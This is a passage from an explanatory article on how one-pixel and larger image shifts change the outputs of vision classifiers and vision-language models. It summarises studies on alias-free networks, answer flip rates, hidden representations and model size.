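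In practice the method did better than the bound. With the Mexican hat filter, DINOv2's worst-case robustness to one-pixel shifts rose from 93.5% to 98.8% for labels and from 62.4% to 95.1% for the nearest neighbour, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible, which is fair for DINOv2 but less so for ConvNeXt-L, whose accuracy dropped from 83.5% to 78.9%.

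The version for cyclic shifts allows crops that wrap around the edges. Every shifted copy of a picture then contains the same set of crops, so consistency is 100%, and DINOv2 lost only about 0.2 points of accuracy. Neither version covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which change the pixel values inside every crop, so the guarantee covers less in practice than in the test.

### A transformer redesigned to resist shifts

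Michaeli and Soudry changed the network itself and trained it on ImageNet alone. They started from XCiT, a vision transformer with an unusual form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches. Standard attention compares each patch with every other patch. XCiT instead compares channels, the separate numbers that describe each patch. With Q and K for two sets of values computed from the patches, the comparison between channels i and j is

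Σₙ K[n, i] · Q[n, j]

where n runs over all patch positions. If the picture moves by a whole patch and wraps around, the same products appear in a different order, so the sum doesn't change. For smaller shifts, the sum also stays the same as long as the maps contain no aliasing. Michaeli and Soudry therefore filtered out the finest waves before each subsampling step and around the activation functions. They also removed the codes that tell the network where each patch lies.

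They trained two sizes of the network and measured consistency under random cyclic shifts:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| XCiT-Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The larger ordinary network was more stable than the smaller one, as with ConvNeXt. But the alias-free redesign helped more than the extra size. The alias-free Nano network was far more consistent than the ordinary Small network, although the Small network is much more accurate.

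Cyclic shifts suit this design, so Michaeli and Soudry also tried crop shifts of up to six pixels. The alias-free Small network had the highest accuracy under the worst shift, ahead of several other transformers, including a standard one with more than three times as many parameters. That standard transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but did surprisingly well when the image moved by fractions of a pixel.

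The filtering is also the main reason the alias-free network took so much longer to train, and the extra training time would be a serious expense with OpenCLIP's two billion images.

### Shifted pictures in vision-language models

Many people now use image recognition through vision-language models, which combine a vision encoder with a language model. Shifting the image can change such a model's answer even if the encoder would still recognise every object, because the answer may depend on small details.

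In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, published in November 2025, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya moved pictures sideways by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels in both directions, with wrap-around. They mainly used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple questions about photographs, designed so that a model cannot answer well without looking at the picture. For each model they counted how many of the shifts changed the answer and how many pictures were affected at least once:

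| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

The last column is a worst-case score over eight shifts, and a typical shift changed far fewer answers. For affected pictures, the answer usually changed at about three of the eight positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were no more stable than the smaller open models, but Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only the first 560 pictures. The two-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

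The smallest shift in the main test was four pixels, not one, although the two-pixel example with the butterflies shows that smaller shifts can also matter. Some models shrink the picture before processing it, which shrinks the shift too. LLaVA-1.5 reduces pictures to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift of a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes about 1.3 pixels.

The answers might also have varied without any shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, which should make the open models' answers repeatable, but they do not report a control that repeated the same question about the same unshifted picture. Models that run on a company's servers can give slightly different answers to identical requests, even with sampling off. If 1% of answers changed for this reason, up to 8% of pictures would show at least one change in eight attempts. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini may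 therefore overstate the effect of the shifts.

On SEED-Bench, a broader set of questions, shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 31% of pictures when the question involved counting or reading text, but for 14% when it concerned the scene as a whole. Counting and reading depend on fine detail, which a change in patch alignment would be expected to disturb.

Stable answers were also more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 79% of the NaturalBench questions correctly overall, and 88% of those on which its answer stayed the same under every visual change, including shifts, small rotations and changes of size. Stability was strongly correlated with the model's confidence (0.76), which supports the view that many changes occur on questions that are difficult for the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the stability of small open models to pick out questions that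 Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. At 92% precision, this method identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% when they used Gemini's own confidence.

### Steady accuracy and changing answers

Average accuracy can hide these changes in vision-language models, as it can in classifiers. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (*SmoothShift*, 2026) applied cyclic shifts to pictures containing text and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer open models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, to answer questions about them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed fairly stable across the shifts. They were studying how to defend models against deliberate attacks and did not report how many individual answers changed.

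*Same Answer, Different Representations*, published in February 2026, provides such counts. Wani, Suglia and colleagues applied the same eight sideways shifts to pictures from SEED-Bench. For Qwen3-VL-2B, 6.2% of the shifts changed the answer, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one changed answer. In one run of 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. These changes almost cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

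Their method also removes most of the doubt about whether repeating a query would give the same answer. They ran the models on their own hardware and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability, with no random sampling.

Wani and colleagues also examined the model's hidden representations, the internal vectors from which it produces an answer. They found that these can change a good deal while the answer stays the same, but the average change from translation was small. In one measurement, a shift moved Qwen3-VL-2B's representation by about 4% of the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, while text written across the picture moved it by 78%. The evidence for large changes therefore comes mainly from added text, and shifts seem to change answers without moving the representation very far.

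### Larger vision-language models

Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families and found that larger models were not more robust, even where they were more accurate. Their main comparison counts the pictures for which at least one change of any kind altered the answer:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 and 8 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.7% |
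| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 and 7 billion | 19.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3, 4 and 12 billion | 47.1% | 67.1% |

These totals include tests in which text on the picture tells the model which answer to give. A larger model may be better at reading such text and more likely to follow it, so the totals are weak evidence about shifts. Even with translation alone, though, the larger Gemma-3 model was more sensitive, with at least one shift affecting 35.5% of pictures, compared with 22.9% for the smaller one.

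With ConvNeXt and XCiT, by contrast, the larger network was more stable. The tasks differ, and a vision-language model can grow mainly in its language part, which does not improve how the encoder handles a shift. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test it against others. They compared models by number of parameters, so their results do not show whether more training data helps.

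### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and most of the open models in these studies with much more capable ones. No one appears to have published a translation test of the leading models of late 2026, so their flip rates under small shifts are unknown.

The nearest evidence concerns brightness. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of each picture in a set of multi-step physics reasoning questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed its answer on at least one copy for 9.6% of pictures, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 21.7%. The rates were much higher for two smaller open models, at 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

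The more accurate models in this comparison changed their answers less often, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both answered more than 90% of the original questions correctly. However, a change in brightness leaves every detail in the same place on the patch grid, so a model could handle it well and still be sensitive to a shift. Jung and colleagues also found that the models often failed on the same pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 31 of the 41 pictures on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer.
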